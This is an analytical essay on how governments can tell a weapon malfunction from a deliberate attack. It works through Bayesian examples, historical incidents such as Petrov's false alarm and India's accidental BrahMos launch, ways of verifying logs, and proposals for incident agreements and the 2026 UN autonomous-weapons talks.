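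## Telling a malfunction from a deliberate attack

A weapon's owner can examine its records after an accident, but a foreign government has to judge the event without them. If an armed drone crosses that government's border and attacks a guard post, the country's radar operators see only a track that ends in an explosion, whatever the cause. The owner's engineers may need weeks to find the cause, but the foreign government may have to respond within hours.

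Puscas's UNIDIR study *AI and International Security* distinguishes two ways in which states escalate without meaning to. In accidental escalation, something goes wrong, such as a weapon firing by mistake. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but doesn't realise that its opponent will think it has crossed a line. Accidental escalation can lead to inadvertent escalation. If a government retaliates after a weapon fires by mistake, it may consider its response measured, but the weapon's owner, which ordered no attack, will see the retaliation as unprovoked.

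### What one incident shows

Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a neighbouring country has hostile intent. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that one of its drones will attack a border post this month. If it doesn't, there is still a 1 per cent chance that a drone will attack the post because of a malfunction. After an attack, Bayes' rule gives the probability of hostile intent as

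(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 85%

If the neighbour's drones are known to be unreliable, with a 10 per cent chance of such a malfunction, the last term in the denominator rises from 0.009 to 0.09 and the probability of intent is only 36 per cent. The result also depends on what officials believed beforehand:

| Belief in hostile intent before the incident | Afterwards, if the malfunction chance is 1% | Afterwards, if it is 10% |
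|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 5% |
| 10% | 85% | 36% |
| 50% | 98% | 83% |

In a crisis, when officials already think an attack is as likely as not, even a notorious record of faults does little to convince them that an incident was an accident. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagines a Taiwanese patrol boat colliding with an uncrewed Chinese vessel during such a crisis. China's command software treats the collision as a deliberate provocation, and the two sides' automated systems escalate it to a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours. The scenario is fictional, so it can't show how likely such a war is. Puscas points out that accidental wars have been relatively rare, because leaders under great tension have usually looked for a way out.

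Whether 85 per cent is enough to justify retaliation depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If retaliating against an innocent country is four times as bad as failing to answer a real attack, a government should retaliate only when it is more than 80 per cent sure the incident was deliberate. In the example with reliable drones, it would retaliate, with a 15 per cent chance of punishing an accident.

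The assumed 50 per cent chance that a hostile government would send the drone matters as much as the malfunction rate. Such a government would seldom choose to send one unarmed drone into an empty field. If the chance is 5 per cent instead, the incident raises the probability of hostile intent to 36 per cent, even when malfunctions are rare. In this example, an incident that would make a poor attack is as weak a sign of hostile intent as one involving a system with a poor safety record.

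Hijacking is a third possible explanation. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that an outsider takes over a drone and attacks the post, the probability that the neighbour attacked deliberately falls from 85 to 74 per cent. Puscas quotes papers that Russia and the State of Palestine submitted to UN talks in 2023. Each paper lists both technical failure and hacking among the risks, so a government that needs to explain an attack could cite either one.

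### Malfunction as an excuse

A poor safety record also protects an attacker. If the other side retaliates only when it is more than 80 per cent confident that an attack was deliberate, a government whose drones often malfunction can order one attack and expect no reply, because that confidence will reach only 36 per cent. This protection is weaker if everyone knows that a hostile government would exploit it. If such a government would attack 90 per cent of the time instead of 50, confidence after one incident rises to 50 per cent. Repeated incidents also weaken the protection. With the original figures, confidence rises to 74 per cent after a second independent incident and 93 per cent after a third.

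However, incidents are not always independent. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course, and Russia said it had planned no strikes on Polish targets. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that one or two drones might stray through a malfunction, but not 19. His argument is strong if each drone would have needed its own fault to stray, but if one jammer or one wrong route file could have diverted them all, 19 drones are little better evidence of intent than one. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, answered that it was not.

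Both sides sometimes find it useful to blame a malfunction. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, and the British government publicly accepted this explanation. A year later the BBC reported, citing Western sources who knew of intercepted messages, that the pilot believed he had permission to fire and launched a missile that missed. If that is correct, the false explanation helped two nuclear powers avoid a confrontation.

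A true explanation may also fail to convince. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States insisted it was an accident, but Iran's leaders called it deliberate. A paper in The Forge, an Australian military journal, quotes Ayatollah Khomeini calling it a "barbaric massacre" and urging Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The paper cites the case to argue that opponents can mistake machine errors for aggression and escalate. But Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, and some historians think fear of American entry into the war helped persuade its leaders. A government that wrongly believes an attack was deliberate can therefore back down instead of escalating.

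### Petrov's false alarm

In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a warning of five American missiles. He was judging his own side's equipment, which gave him an advantage over anyone judging a foreign weapon. He knew the satellite system was new and thought it unreliable. He also expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first, because missiles launched minutes earlier would still have been below their horizon.

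He reported a malfunction to his superiors. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

A rough calculation shows why the number of missiles mattered. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was one in 1,000, the chance that an attack would begin with only five missiles was one in 100, and the chance of a false alarm like this one was one in 1,000. The probability that the warning was real would then be about 1 per cent. If half of all attacks began with only five missiles, that probability would be 33 per cent.

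Petrov did not make this calculation, and thirty years later he told the BBC that the odds had seemed about even. At even odds, his decision also depended on the consequences of a mistake. Reporting a false attack might have started a war, while the radars would have confirmed a real one within minutes. His superiors might not have waited for that confirmation. Relations with Washington were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

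Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that automation bias could make such scepticism rarer if the warnings came from an AI system. Engineers would also have to train the system largely on simulated attacks, because no large set of real ones exists. But Horowitz adds that software could recognise launches sooner, giving leaders more time to check a warning before they act on it.

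### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile. It carried no live warhead, and nobody died. According to Pakistan, it flew 124 kilometres into the country, spent 3 minutes and 44 seconds in Pakistani airspace and crashed near Mian Channu. The BrahMos is not known to use AI to choose its targets, but the case shows how two nuclear-armed governments dealt with an accidental launch.

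| Date | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Knows that it has lost a missile but makes no public statement | Tracks the missile from its launch and finds the wreckage |
| 10 March | Still makes no public statement | Announces that a "high-speed flying object" came from India and demands an explanation |
| 11 March | Blames a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, expresses regret and orders an inquiry | |
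| 12 March | | Calls an internal inquiry insufficient and demands a joint one |
| 23 August | Dismisses three air force officers for departing from procedures | Rejects the inquiry's findings and repeats its demand |

Pakistan had good reasons to suspect an accident. India had fired a single unarmed missile during a quiet period, and it hit nothing of military value. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because its officers thought something had gone wrong.

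India did little to help them reach that conclusion. The two armies have a hotline, but Bloomberg's sources said India did not use it. In 2005 the two governments agreed to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles. India publicly admitted the incident only after Pakistan had revealed it, so the admission was weaker evidence of good faith than a call on the first evening would have been.

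The explanation also changed, from a technical malfunction to rule-breaking by officers. In court papers reported in 2024, the air force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in. If so, the equipment may have worked as designed. A suspicious Pakistani officer could take the change as a sign of dishonesty, although early explanations of accidents are often wrong for innocent reasons.

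In May 2025 India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases during a four-day conflict. Another accidental launch would now be much harder to explain, particularly in a crisis.

### Evidence that could settle a case

| Evidence | Who usually has it first | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | Both sides | Where the weapon came from and when it turned | Whether a fault, an intruder or an officer made it turn |
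| Wreckage | The country where it fell | The type of weapon, whether it was armed and perhaps its stored route | Who chose the route, and why |
| Telemetry and command logs | The owner | The weapon's condition and the orders it received | Whether the owner or an intruder altered the record |
| Intercepted conversations | Either side's intelligence service | What commanders and crews thought they were doing | Whether the service has quoted them fairly |

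Governments often withhold this evidence even when it would clear someone. Moscow called the Korean airliner's flight a spy mission. Soviet searchers secretly recovered the plane's flight recorders in 1983, but Moscow did not admit having them until 1992. An internal memo from December 1983 advised against handing them over, partly because Western governments could use the data to support their own account. After Russia released the recordings, UN aviation investigators concluded that the crew had probably left the autopilot holding a constant heading and had not noticed the plane drifting off course.

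Owners also have more respectable reasons for secrecy. Publishing telemetry reveals a weapon's range and weaknesses, and publishing an intercepted message shows the enemy which radio channel is insecure. An owner may not know the cause yet, and if it announces a guess that proves wrong, its next statement will be less credible.

A government's claim of malfunction is weak evidence, because a guilty government will also make it. An offer that would be riskier for a guilty government than for an innocent one is better evidence. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an innocent government would let foreign inspectors examine its records, and a 5 per cent chance that a guilty one would. The offer alone would then reduce the estimated probability of a deliberate attack from 85 to 32 per cent.

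Logs may still be unconvincing, because an intruder with enough access to give a drone orders may also be able to change its records. One safeguard is for the drone to compute a short digital fingerprint of its log every minute and send it to a neutral body. Inspectors could then detect any later change, because the log would no longer match the fingerprint. The method doesn't show that the entries were true when they were recorded, since a drone that has accepted false navigation signals will record the wrong position.

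A learned system's log might record "tank, 0.93" without showing why the network chose that label. Inspectors could run the recorded image through the same network to see whether it repeats the mistake. A repeat would confirm the error but not rule out that the owner had trained the network to make it. The owner would also have to hand over the network, which would help a rival search for other images that fool it.

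Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this problem with nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty banned a Soviet missile that looked identical to a permitted one from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and experts on both sides could check the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. That is true of evidence about the network's reasoning, but much of a typical inquiry would concern ordinary facts, such as whether anyone sent an order to attack.

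### Rules and channels between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of collisions and near misses between their warships. It forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships, requires ships to signal their intentions, and has naval officers meet every year to discuss what went wrong. Horowitz proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, under which states would share information about systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents.

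In the inference example, the main benefit would come from routine peacetime reports. If each side had reported dozens of minor faults over several years, the other would have some basis for estimating a malfunction rate instead of guessing between 1 and 10 per cent. A dishonest government could report invented faults to prepare an excuse, but it would also be telling its allies and customers that its drones were unreliable.

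Horowitz acknowledges that software accidents are hard to prove and that outsiders cannot see how autonomous a system is. States may also fear that sharing information will reveal capabilities or help a rival make its own systems more reliable. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime and thinks the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. That agreement also did not stop two Soviet warships from intentionally bumping two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

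There has been little detailed work on such an agreement. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to the Center for a New American Security to study one. One participant in the resulting workshop thought that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

A hotline is a simpler way for an owner to report a fault before the other side has decided what it means, but both sides have to be willing to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An owner could also use a hotline to lie about what happened.

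Armed forces could mark autonomous craft with a light or a radio signal. But an operator can often change a craft's degree of autonomy in software, so a marking may be out of date or deliberately false. Marking a boat as uncrewed may also invite attack, because a rival captain would know that ramming it would kill nobody. The paper in The Forge argues that commanders take more risks when no lives are at stake, and gives as an example the Russian fighter that collided with an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023.

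Rules of behaviour avoid this problem because both sides can check compliance by radar. Suppose two countries agree to keep armed drones at least 10 kilometres from their border. If a drone strays into the strip at 150 kilometres an hour, its owner has four minutes to warn the other country before it crosses. A hostile government could use the same four minutes to falsely claim a malfunction, and an army that needs to watch the border closely may refuse to keep its armed drones out of the strip.

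The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to test their systems, train their operators and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz, but Russia and China were not among the early endorsers. It is not legally binding and sets up no procedure for explaining an accident to an opponent.

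If better testing reduces the chance of a malfunction from 10 to 1 per cent but communication does not improve, there will be a tenth as many accidents, but the opponent's belief that each one was deliberate will rise from 36 to 85 per cent. Making drones more reliable is still worthwhile, because accidents kill people whatever the opponent concludes. But the owners of reliable weapons have more need of a credible way to report the rare malfunction.

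### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva, Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028 to produce a draft protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) adds that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, and presents the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls.

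The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The parties gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. Most participating governments disagreed with Russia, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

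*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold considers the result a defeat that leaves Russia and the United States each with a veto over binding rules. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

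Even a binding treaty might not help much with explaining an accident. The main dispute in Geneva is about whether existing law is enough and how much control people must keep over the use of force. A rule requiring human control would give observers another reason to think any attack was deliberate, unless the rule also required the system's owner to report and document failures.

Two rivals can agree on such reports without waiting for the other parties, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. Horowitz suggests that an agreement on autonomous systems could build on existing US-Chinese talks about incidents at sea.
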